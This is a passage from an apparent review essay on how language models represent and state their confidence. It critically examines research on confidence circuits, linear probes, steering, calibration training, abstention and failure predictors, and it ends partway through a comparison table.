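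The selection of questions limits this argument. The team had already chosen questions on which the true answer lowered the rating, and on these the model probably has a strong preference for its own answer. For questions on which the true answer raised the rating, the same method found a different circuit, in which attention heads played a much larger role and none of the top ten components were shared with the first.

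Zhao and colleagues take the lack of overlap as confirmation that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also means that neither list of components is a circuit for confidence in general. The model gives the same kind of number at the same position for both sets of questions, but the components that matter depend on which questions the researchers select. The team partly accepts this, describing the first circuit as a compact core and the full system for estimating confidence as still unknown.

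### A direct comparison with the answer circuit

The team also mapped a circuit for answering, using the same questions and method but scoring connections by their effect on the answer's logit. They compared the two circuits in only one model, Qwen2.5-3B, and on one dataset, PopQA. The circuits share three of their ten highest-ranked components (a Jaccard index of 0.18) and seven of their top twenty (0.21). The answer circuit runs through earlier and middle layers, while the confidence circuit is denser near the output.

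Whether three out of ten is a small overlap depends on the baseline. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 MLP layers and 576 attention heads, so two random sets of ten from the whole network would share 10 × 10 / 612 = 0.16 components on average, far fewer than three. If both sets contained only MLP layers, they would share 10 × 10 / 36 = 2.8 on average, so an overlap of three would be about what we'd expect by chance.

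The overlap is low compared with the average index of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between unrelated tasks using the same method. But the indices aren't directly comparable, because their circuits contained roughly the top 10% of components, whereas ten components are less than 2% of this network.

The two circuits also differ in how individual connections contribute. For connections among the top ten components, the answer scores and confidence scores have a cosine similarity of 0.004, so a connection's effect on one output does not predict its effect on the other. This is evidence against a direct readout by the same late components. It is weaker evidence about the earlier stages, because ranking components by effect size favours those close to the output, where each task has to produce its own kind of token.

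The comparison uses only questions the model got wrong, so what the team calls the factual retrieval circuit comes from failed attempts at retrieval. The overlap might be different for questions the model answered correctly.

Zhao and colleagues explain the mismatch using Teplica and colleagues' finding that uncertainty arises largely in the parts of a network that produce the answer. They propose that the circuit for stated confidence doesn't pass this uncertainty on and produces a high rating by default. This is possible, but finding the same circuit in every dataset doesn't show that the rating is unaffected by the model's uncertainty. The same components can pass on an input that varies from question to question, just as the same final matrix produces every word a model writes.

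### Lowering the rating by intervention

The team next tried to correct the overconfidence by changing the outputs of the ten highest-ranked components. They either replaced each output with its average or subtracted an average "overconfidence" vector at various strengths, which preserves more information about the individual question. The best settings lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama.

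An ECE of 0.018 is excellent, but a constant rating can do even better if it happens to match the model's accuracy. The Brier score helps to detect this, because it penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model with accuracy *a* gives every answer the rating *a*, its score is

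*a*(1 − *a*)² + (1 − *a*)*a*² = *a*(1 − *a*).

Llama's accuracy on PopQA appears to be about 20%, for which the formula gives 0.16. Llama's Brier score after the intervention was 0.161, so a model that rated every answer 20% would have done about as well on both measures. The version of the intervention that produced this score replaced the components' outputs with averages, which could plausibly have made the ratings nearly constant. If Llama's true accuracy is a few points higher, the ratings would still distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether they do.

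Qwen's results on PopQA show how misleading ECE can be here. At a steering strength of 0.8, ECE and the Brier score were both 0.170. When a model rates every answer 0, both scores equal the fraction of answers it got right, because only right answers add error. Qwen was most likely right 17% of the time and rated almost every answer 0. ECE alone would still show a 65% improvement over the original model.

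In some settings, the steered ratings still separated right from wrong answers better. On NQOpen, the same reasoning puts Qwen's accuracy at about 20%, and the best steering strength gave an ECE of 0.103 and a Brier score of 0.159. A constant rating of 20% would get about the same Brier score with no penalty for miscalibration. The steered ratings' score includes such a penalty, so they must still have separated right from wrong answers to some degree. On MMLU, Qwen's best Brier score was 0.263, slightly worse than the 0.25 that any model gets by rating every answer 50%.

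The team also compared the interventions with methods that correct the ratings after the model has written them. One of these, Platt scaling, uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from the stated rating to the probability that the answer is correct. It achieved a lower ECE than either intervention on the network in all four combinations of model and dataset tested, including an ECE of 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. The team presents its method as a complement to such corrections and doesn't claim to outperform them.

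Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so ECE can evidently fall a lot without any new information about which answers are wrong. The interventions do show that the selected components can control the level of the rating, but they provide little evidence that these components were suppressing a better estimate elsewhere in the network.

### Two nearly perpendicular directions

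Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for such an estimate more directly in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, trivia and two other sets of questions. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and they calculated how often it was right over 50 attempts at each problem. Another prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but only to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could.

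Unlike the rating that Kumaran and colleagues traced in Gemma, this one is a prediction made before any answer exists, so it can't depend on a check of the finished answer.

For each prompt, Miao and Ungar trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions, and the other explained up to 85% of the variance in the confidence ratings. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer.

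They conclude that the model holds well-calibrated information about its accuracy in one direction and produces its stated confidence from another, nearly orthogonal direction. On this view, the model is overconfident because it fails to use the accuracy information it already has when it states its confidence.

As with the verdict and P(IK) probes in Gemma, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that the two probes read unrelated signals in a space this large. The cosine similarity of random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, or 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen 2.5 7B's residual stream. The result rules out that the two probes read along the same line, but they could still read related signals.

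### Why perpendicular probes can read the same signal

Two probes produce related outputs when the features they read tend to vary together, even if their weights are perpendicular. If **w**ₐ is the weight vector for accuracy, **w**꜀ the vector for confidence and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, the correlation between the two predictions is

correlation = **w**ₐᵀΣ**w**꜀ / √(**w**ₐᵀΣ**w**ₐ × **w**꜀ᵀΣ**w**꜀).

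Cosine similarity is the same expression with Σ removed. The two agree if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is generally not true of a language model's activations.

A hypothetical network has a state with only two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂. The first measures how strongly the network recalls a fact, and the second measures how familiar the name in the question is. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because models tend to remember facts about familiar names. In this network, accuracy depends only on *x*₁ and the stated rating depends only on *x*₂.

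A probe for accuracy will then learn the weights (1, 0) and a probe for the rating will learn (0, 1). The cosine similarity between these weights is zero, but the probes' predictions are *x*₁ and *x*₂, which have a correlation of 0.9. A question with a recall strength of 2 will on average have a familiarity of 1.8, and both probes will give it a high score. Someone who saw only the weights would wrongly conclude that the model's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

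The result also depends on how researchers find the directions. Many studies, including several described earlier, subtract the average state for low-scoring examples from the average state for high-scoring ones. In the two-feature network, questions with high accuracy have a high *x*₁ and, because of the correlation, a high *x*₂. The difference between averages therefore points along (1, 0.9) for accuracy and along (0.9, 1) for confidence. The cosine similarity of these directions is 1.8/1.81, or 0.99, so they are almost identical, even though the other method gives perpendicular directions for the same network.

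Something similar may have happened in Qwen. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of probe weights, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions rose as high as 0.26. Kumaran's follow-up study also used differences between averages and found a similarity of about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B, but it compared stated confidence with option probability rather than accuracy.

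The difference between the prompts is another reason for caution. The accuracy probe was trained on states in which the model was about to solve a problem, and the confidence probe on states in which it was about to write a number. A network can represent the same quantity along different directions in different contexts. Researchers could check for this by testing whether each probe still predicts accurately on the other prompt.

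Miao and Ungar recognise that one direction per quantity may not be enough, and their appendix adds two tests to cosine similarity. They first extracted ten directions for each quantity and looked for the most strongly correlated combinations across the two sets. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, and most layers had a maximum between 0.23 and 0.36. The maximum in the two-feature example would be 0.9. They also tried to predict each quantity from the other's directions and found that less than 9% of the total explained variance was shared.

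These results make it unlikely that Qwen closely resembles the example, and they are much better evidence of a dissociation than the cosine of 0.04. However, the ten accuracy directions seem to have captured only part of the signal. They explained roughly 17% to 28% of the variance in accuracy that the confidence directions did not, while the best probe in the main experiment explained 55% overall.

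In another test, they removed all ten confidence directions from the activations and retrained the accuracy probe, which kept 72% to 96% of its original explanatory power, depending on the layer. When they removed the accuracy directions instead, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99%. The accuracy signal was therefore mostly separable from the rating, but in some layers more than a quarter of the signal lay in the directions that predict the rating.

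A dissociation between the signals also partly restates the behaviour it is meant to explain. One probe predicts the model's accuracy and the other predicts its ratings, so the two can't agree closely if accuracy and ratings don't. Suppose the network uses one signal to solve problems, then adds so much unrelated variation on the way to the rating that little of the signal survives. Probes that predict accuracy and ratings well would then share little variance, even though both outputs began in the same circuit. The geometry describes the signals only at the point where the researchers read them, so it doesn't show whether they have a common origin.

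### Rating a problem and solving it in one prompt

Miao and Ungar's third prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine similarity between the two directions, each computed as a difference in averages, reached +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, it was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this reversal the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for engagement, which inflates its confidence.

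The design makes that explanation doubtful. The joint prompt tells the model to give its rating first and then solve the problem, and the researchers say they took their activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate them. Whatever reversed the relationship must come from how the network processes the prompt. Also, one prompt ends with "Confidence:", so the next token should be a number, while the other ends with instructions on how to format the final answer.

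A similarity of −0.63 is much too far from zero to be chance, and it doesn't indicate that the signals are separate. If the model tended to give higher ratings to problems it was less likely to solve, the states for high ratings would resemble the states for low accuracy, and the two directions would point opposite ways. The rating would then depend on the same features as accuracy, with the sign reversed, and someone who knew about the reversal could use the rating to predict mistakes.

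When the researchers steered the model's confidence during a joint response, its accuracy fell, and larger shifts in the rating came with larger drops in accuracy. This is one of the few cases where an intervention on stated confidence also changed the answers. Shared circuits would explain the drop, but so would general damage to the model, since the steering vectors were very large. Adding a random vector of the same length at the same tokens would show how much accuracy the model loses for reasons unrelated to confidence.

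### Writing an outside estimate into the rating

For their steering experiments, Miao and Ungar collected ratings of each problem under 11 versions of the rating-only prompt. Ten of these contained a note about how cautious to be, such as an instruction to rate most problems below 20. For each problem that received ratings both below 25 and above 75, they subtracted the average state that led to the low ratings from the average state that led to the high ones. They then averaged these differences across problems.

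Comparing each problem with itself removes the effects of topic and difficulty, but also of everything else that distinguishes one problem from another, including the model's chance of solving it. The resulting vector represents the difference between a model given reason to sound cautious and one that wasn't. It can raise or lower the ratings in general, but there is no reason for it to carry information about which should be low.

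The steering vector controls the level of the ratings well. At a strength of −0.75, Llama's average rating on mathematics problems was 18, compared with 45 without steering and 86 at +0.75. Strengths are multiples of the residual stream's average length, so the vector was up to three quarters of that length, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used at most 15%. A vector from mathematics problems also shifted ratings on trivia and other questions, although the change in Qwen was small. On MMLU, its average rating moved only from 58 to 69 over the whole range of strengths.

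The researchers then combined steering with the accuracy probe. For each new problem, the probe estimated the model's chance of success from the model's state before it started solving. A conversion curve, measured on other problems, gave the steering strength that would on average produce a rating equal to that estimate. The model rated the problem 50 times at that strength, and the researchers took the average as the final rating. The model solved the problem in separate runs without steering, so steering could not affect its answers.

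The table gives ECE on mathematics problems, in percentage points.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 |

The ratings improved greatly in all three models, but the improvement factors vary more widely than the "4–7×" Miao and Ungar report. Unlike the averaging in Llama on PopQA, this correction is specific to each problem, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration.

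However, all the information about the individual problem comes from the probe, which researchers trained on the model's record of right and wrong answers. Steering makes the model write down a number that the probe has already produced. Printing the probe's estimate directly would be simpler and probably at least as accurate. The result confirms that steering can set the rating without changing how the model solves problems, but it doesn't show that steering repairs a faulty connection in the network between problem-solving and the stated rating.

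It is also unclear what the probe detects. Mathematics problems vary widely in difficulty, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a classifier given only the text of a question could sometimes match a probe. If the probe mainly detects hard problems, it would be too strong to say that the model "knows" when it is likely to be wrong. The network would contain cues that an outside observer could use to estimate its success, but would not have combined them into an estimate of its own.

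### Training the step from estimate to rating

Training is another way to test whether a model already has a usable estimate. If the model can learn to give accurate ratings with little internal change, it probably had the information before training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports such an experiment, in which the model reasons about a factual question, answers it and then rates its answer.

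The researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the rating *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1. A right answer earns 2*p* − *p*² and a wrong one earns −*p*². If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* = *q*. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.09 if it says 30% and −0.27 if it says 90%. It does best by stating its true chance of success, provided that something in the network tracks that chance.

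Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A constant rating at the model's final accuracy would have scored 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230, so the trained model's ratings distinguished right from wrong answers rather than just being lower every time. In a separate comparison, the share of wrong answers rated above 50% fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Adjusting the original ratings with a single temperature setting left that share at 69.4%.

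The researchers compared the model's output probabilities before and after training, token by token. The probabilities changed almost entirely at the digit of the rating and barely at the reasoning tokens. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to states from intermediate layers, to see which ratings were most probable at each layer. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high ratings for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers gave many of the wrong answers low ratings.

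A third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the arrangement of a model's states before and after training. A value of 1 means that the relative distances between examples did not change. CKA stayed close to 1 in every layer at the token where the model states its confidence. The researchers conclude that the original model already had a weak structure related to confidence, and that training sharpened how the model translates it into a rating.

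In their second experiment, they trained a model to write a warning marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. This time, CKA at the marker fell progressively in the late layers. CKA can therefore detect a substantial change, which makes the stable result for ratings more credible.

The CKA result isn't conclusive, because CKA mostly reflects the directions along which states vary most, and training could alter a small but important direction with little effect on it. The researchers also measured CKA only at the tokens that carry the signal, so a new evaluation of the answer that built up over the reasoning tokens might go undetected until it reached the rating. The weights changed by similar amounts and in similar places in both experiments, so the training was not confined to a few late components.

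The patching results from the same study suggest that much of the relevant information comes from earlier tokens. Training may have mainly changed how the network converts that information into a number. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that late layers could raise or lower the rating after the model had given its answer.

The signal that a late conversion turns into a rating could come from any source. The trained rating could depend, for example, on how strongly the model favoured its answer, on the difficulty of the question or on a separate check made during the reasoning. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could disrupt the components that retrieve the fact, keep the written reasoning and answer fixed, and compare the effect on the ratings before and after training. If the disruption changed the ratings more after training, training would have made them more dependent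 on the answer circuit.

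## What a shared or separate circuit implies for reading a model's uncertainty

Training that ties a model's confidence rating more closely to its answer circuit is an improvement only if it makes the rating more trustworthy. The argument that it does has three steps, and each can fail even when the one before it holds. First, the confidence signal depends on the components that produced the answer. Second, the signal therefore carries information about how the network reached that answer. Third, anyone who reads the signal learns the model's real uncertainty.

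### From a shared circuit to a trustworthy signal

The evidence that confidence depends on the components that produce the answer is stronger for a P(IK) probe than for a stated rating. Experiments by Teplica and colleagues support this dependence for the probe, at least for the layers and positions that carry the subject of the question. The evidence is weaker for a stated rating because interventions at Gemma 3 27B's answer-start position left the rating unchanged when the written answer stayed the same. A result about the probe is therefore no reason to trust the stated rating.

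A model's confidence signal can depend on some of the same components as its answer without indicating whether the answer is right. When a model reads *Sciurus carolinensis*, its early layers have to combine the fragments of the name. The model needs this step both to name the animal and to rate its answer sensibly, but the step is the same whether the later recall succeeds or fails. If the confidence signal shared only these layers with the answer, it would carry no information about the recall. To be informative, the signal has to vary with how well the recall goes when the question stays the same.

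Whether a confidence signal reflects a model's "real uncertainty" depends on whether that term means how much the model's answers vary when someone asks the same question many times, or the chance that the answer is wrong. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia 97 times out of 100, a signal that accurately reflected its recall would show high confidence even though the answer is wrong.

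### Shared circuits share their errors

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. In 20 of these, it recalled the fact weakly and guessed. In the other 10, it had firmly learned something false, perhaps because the mistake is common in its training text. A readout of recall strength flags the 20 guesses but misses the 10 falsehoods, because the model recalls them as strongly as it recalls facts. A separate evaluator that catches half of each kind flags 15 errors. Together, the readout and the evaluator flag 25.

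| Signal | Guesses flagged (of 20) | Falsehoods flagged (of 10) | Total (of 30) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall strength | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.83 |
| Separate evaluator | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Either one | 20 | 5 | 25 | 0.92 |

The AUROC values are optimistic because they depend on neither signal ever flagging a right answer. A readout of recall strength would also flag lucky guesses. If it flagged 15 of the 70 right answers, only 20 of its 35 flagged answers would be wrong.

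The evaluator has the lower AUROC, so a researcher who could keep only one signal would drop it. Its value lies entirely in detecting the five falsehoods that the other signal can't. If the evaluator had learned the same falsehoods from the same training text, it would detect none of them, and adding it would gain nothing, however separate its circuit was. Its value therefore depends on whether it uses different information, such as an association that the finished answer triggers but the question did not. Researchers can check this by scoring an evaluator only on errors the model makes consistently.

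The 20:10 split is invented, and the real proportions are hard to find. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) provides partial evidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. It got 48.2% of the questions right every time, 36.5% wrong every time and 15.4% right only sometimes, so more than 70% of its wrong answers came from questions it never got right. But these counts don't distinguish between repeating the same wrong answer and making ten different guesses.

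### What a separate evaluator leaves out

A separate evaluator has the opposite weakness, because it rates the answer and not the process that produced it. If a model's recall leaves "Canberra" and "Sydney" about equally likely and it happens to write "Canberra", an evaluator that recognises the right name may rate the answer 95%. That rating helps someone who only wants to use that answer, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to rely on the model for many such questions, because the next run may produce "Sydney". A recall signal of about 50% describes that risk better.

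The process matters even more in work with several steps. A model can reach the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, and checking only the total would miss them. The arithmetic check that Bertolazzi and colleagues found is an extreme case. It compares written digits and does not use the sum the network computes, so its verdict is not a report on the calculation.

### When a model declines to answer

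A confidence signal may also influence what the model does next. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects decisions to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

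OpenAI's GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. The probability it had given its answer when it had to answer predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of related reference material did. The model abstained about half the time when its confidence was near 77%.

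GPT-4o declined many questions, but its accuracy rose only a little. It gave 637 right answers in the first round and 300 in the second. If its other choices stayed roughly the same, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. So the confidence that drives a model's decision to answer or decline can be a rather weak guide to which answers are wrong.

To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. They built the steering vector from 50 correct answers, half with a wide margin between the best option and the option to abstain and half with a narrow one. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised the abstention rate from 28.2% to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 59.2% in the low-confidence condition and 53.7% in the high-confidence condition.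 The additional answers in the high-confidence condition must have been right about half the time, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, attributed 67.1% of the change to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options and another 26.2% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67.1% figure is less informative than it looks because Gemma always wrote its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the option to abstain was more probable than the best real answer. The margin between the two practically determines the decision, and the team built the steering vector from that same margin. The experiment shows that a direction in the residual stream controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer and not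 just a preference for option 5.

In another experiment, the models were prompted to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't apply it literally. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%.

Stated confidence ratings and option probabilities correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, the two together predicted abstention better than either did alone, although the ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that both are incomplete readouts of a richer internal state. In Gemma, a linear probe at the answer-start position explained 39% of the variance in the later rating and 58% of the variance in option probability.

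The 39% is higher than the roughly 20% found at the same position with open trivia questions. The format may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice prompt lists the candidate answers and the network can assess them before picking one. A probe at the end of the question, before the options, predicted almost nothing. Answering and rating may therefore be less clearly separated by token position for multiple-choice questions. Even so, the state before the answer distinguished right from wrong choices with an AUROC of only 0.59.

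The follow-up by Kumaran compares how well a signal predicts abstention with how well it predicts correctness:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

The gap for stated ratings averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format. The eight models included GPT-4o and a preview of Google's Gemini Flash 3. The average gap for option probability was indistinguishable from zero. The result also held for models that write out their reasoning, with a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

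A model's confidence rating can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness without containing any special signal of commitment. If a model abstains whenever its rating is below 60, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if its AUROC for correctness is 0.7. Kumaran recognises this and relies on the part of the rating that option probability can't predict. That part still predicted abstention but not correctness. Kumaran reasons that if the rating were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remaining part would predict neither.

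That conclusion doesn't follow if the model's decision to answer depends on the same noisy estimate. Random error in the estimate would lower both the rating and the willingness to answer, so the remainder would predict abstention but not correctness, as it did. In several combinations, though, a lower remainder went with more correct answers, which random error alone would not explain.

In reasoning models, stated ratings separated right from wrong answers better than option probability did in four of the seven combinations where both were available. After a long chain of reasoning, the final choice is often nearly certain, so its probability contains little information about earlier doubts.

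### Probes on new tasks

A probe is useful only if it still works on questions unlike those in its training set. If a model produced the same signal of success for every kind of answer, a probe trained on one dataset should work on the next. But Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a predictor trained on trivia did little better than chance at predicting whether a model would fill in missing words correctly.

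Newer results differ between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested correctness probes across three datasets without retraining them. The probe for a Llama model beat always guessing the more common outcome by an average of 18.9 percentage points on its own dataset and 15.2 points on the others. On datasets other than their own, the probes for a Gemma model and a Qwen model were less accurate on average than that baseline.

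A probe's accuracy also depends on its training data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had AUROC values between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, which shows that the information was present but lay along a different direction from the one the old probes used.

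Training a probe on three datasets at once improved its transfer to a dataset it had not seen in all five instruction-tuned models tested, by 24 to 42 percentage points on science questions. This is good evidence that different kinds of question share some signal. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found good transfer even from a single dataset, but both of its datasets contain mathematics problems.

Related research trains probes to tell true statements from false ones, which is not quite the same as recognising a model's own errors. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did detect these lies, but its training data included the domains it was tested on, so it may have learned several separate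 cues.

Whether a probe transfers to other kinds of statements can depend on its layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on simple factual statements but almost exactly backwards on negated versions of them. Probes in the middle layers worked on both.

The wording of statements can also make a probe appear to transfer, or appear to fail. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers that use only the words of the statements. When trained on statements comparing the sizes of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish translations, the wording-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.49, while the probes on two Llama 2 models had an accuracy of 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' success. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the wording-only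 classifier scored 0.00 and the probe on the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.07, so that probe had probably learned little more than a verbal pattern.

None of this requires a separate confidence circuit for each task, because a probe may pick up a general confidence signal mixed with local cues such as topic or phrasing.

### Reading the whole response

Gnosis, the system presented in Ghasemabadi and Niu's *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), uses much more of the language model than a single state. It takes the last-layer states at every token and the attention maps of every head, which record how strongly each token attends to the others. It compresses these to a fixed size and passes them through a small added network of about 5 million parameters, which estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The language model stays unchanged. The "internal circuits" in the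 paper's subtitle are parts of this added network, not circuits found in the language model.

They trained Gnosis on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model they studied.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
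| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Gnosis did worst on academic questions, the only kind missing from the training data, for all four models in the main comparison. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the written answers, sometimes did better than Gnosis. On mathematics answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis scored 0.85. The claim that Gnosis "consistently outperforms" large judges is therefore too strong, although Gnosis costs far less to run.

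A version trained on Qwen3 1.7B also worked on larger models in the same family without retraining. It scored 0.93 on the mathematics answers of a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.96 for a version trained on that model. This transfer is useful, but it casts doubt on the term "self-awareness". A version trained only on the small model can't have learned anything peculiar to the larger one, so it must use features that the models share. Some of these may be visible in the text, such as hesitation or the length of a solution. Ghasemabadi and Niu found that transfer worked best between models with similar response styles, which fits this explanation.

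Gnosis could also judge unfinished responses. Given 40% of a mathematics solution, it matched the other methods' results on the full text. A prediction that early may partly reflect how hard the problem is. The main comparison doesn't include a classifier trained only on the wording and length of the same answers, which would show how much the internal data adds.

### How far stated confidence departs from internal measures

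The benchmark in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) compares how sure a model sounds with how consistently it makes the same claim. For each claim, another language model rates the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. The researchers then sample 20 more responses and measure the share that supports the claim. The score for a response is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − agreement|.

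They average this evenly over all levels of agreement from 0 to 1. When the prompts did not ask the models to express doubt, the averages for 16 models on ten datasets ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. A model that always sounds completely certain would score 0.5. With the best of several simple prompts for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

A model that sounded exactly half sure of everything would score higher than all of these. Its decisiveness would differ from the agreement by 0.25 on average, which gives a score of 0.75. A higher score can therefore come from more hedging in general, even if the model gets no better at choosing which claims to hedge. The correlations between average decisiveness and average agreement across datasets are more direct evidence of a mismatch. They were between −0.22 and 0.23 in 14 of the 16 models.

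Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its own confidence, and report that these improved faithfulness by up to 61%. They also found that two methods for matching confidence to accuracy made faithfulness much worse. The two goals can conflict because a model that repeats the same false answer in every sample must sound certain to be faithful but doubtful to be well calibrated.

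Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated and internal confidence more directly in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The correlation between this rating and the probability the model assigned to the chosen option averaged only 0.135 across individual questions. A correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation.

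The correlation rose to 0.48 between averages for whole tasks and models. A rating can therefore reflect which settings a model is generally confident in but be of little use for deciding which answer to check. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, had worse calibration than base models, with an ECE of 0.287 compared with 0.191.

These correlations could be weak even if one circuit produced both the ratings and the option probabilities. Many ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and many of the probabilities are close to 1. If a network turned probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 into the same "9", most of the correlation would disappear. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel for this reason. Ratings that were more spread out tended to follow the probabilities better, though their values were further from the probabilities.

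Criticism, approval and irrelevant text before the question all raised the model's confidence ratings and weakened their link with the probabilities. Asking the model to make its ratings reflect the probabilities in its final layer didn't significantly help. The ratings evidently depend partly on the surrounding conversation, so they could fail to fully reflect even a good internal estimate.

### An attempt to train the missing link

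Cacioli tried to close this gap by training, and preregistered the method and decision rules. Before training, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly every answer the top rating, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli used the ten sampled answers to set a confidence target for each question, from 5% if none was right to 95% if all were. To avoid training the model on false answers, Cacioli planned to keep only questions where its most common answer was correct.

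The training failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target, so the model could do well in training by writing "95%" every time.

In a run that was not part of the registered plan, Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. Almost all the new ratings were either 5% or 95%. The model was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so it was still overconfident at the top and had become underconfident at the bottom. Accuracy again fell by about 7.5 percentage points, so the training changed how the model answered as well as how it rated its answers.

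The label "self-consistency" is misleading because the targets count correct answers, not matching ones. If the model gives the same false name ten times, its self-consistency is perfect, but its target is 5%. The training therefore used the answer key and could teach the model to express low confidence in false answers it has firmly learned, which training on actual self-consistency could not do. The ten-sample signal for which Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 also relies on the answer key, so a user who doesn't already know the answers can't achieve that result.

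The results were weaker on academic questions, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, so much of what the model had learned about trivia did not carry over. The improvement could also have come from learning which questions are hard, without any closer connection to the recall of a particular fact.

### Choosing what to read

The same study compares several signals from the original model on the same trivia questions. The stated rating had an AUROC of 0.554, and the entropy of the first token's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701. A linear probe at the last answer token scored 0.805 in the last layer and 0.837 in the middle of the network. In Gemma 3 27B, however, token probability was only slightly better than the stated rating, and in some reasoning models it was worse.

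| Signal | What it reads | Access needed | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How strongly the network favoured the answer it wrote | Output probabilities | Firmly learned falsehoods, and doubts that a long chain of reasoning has already settled |
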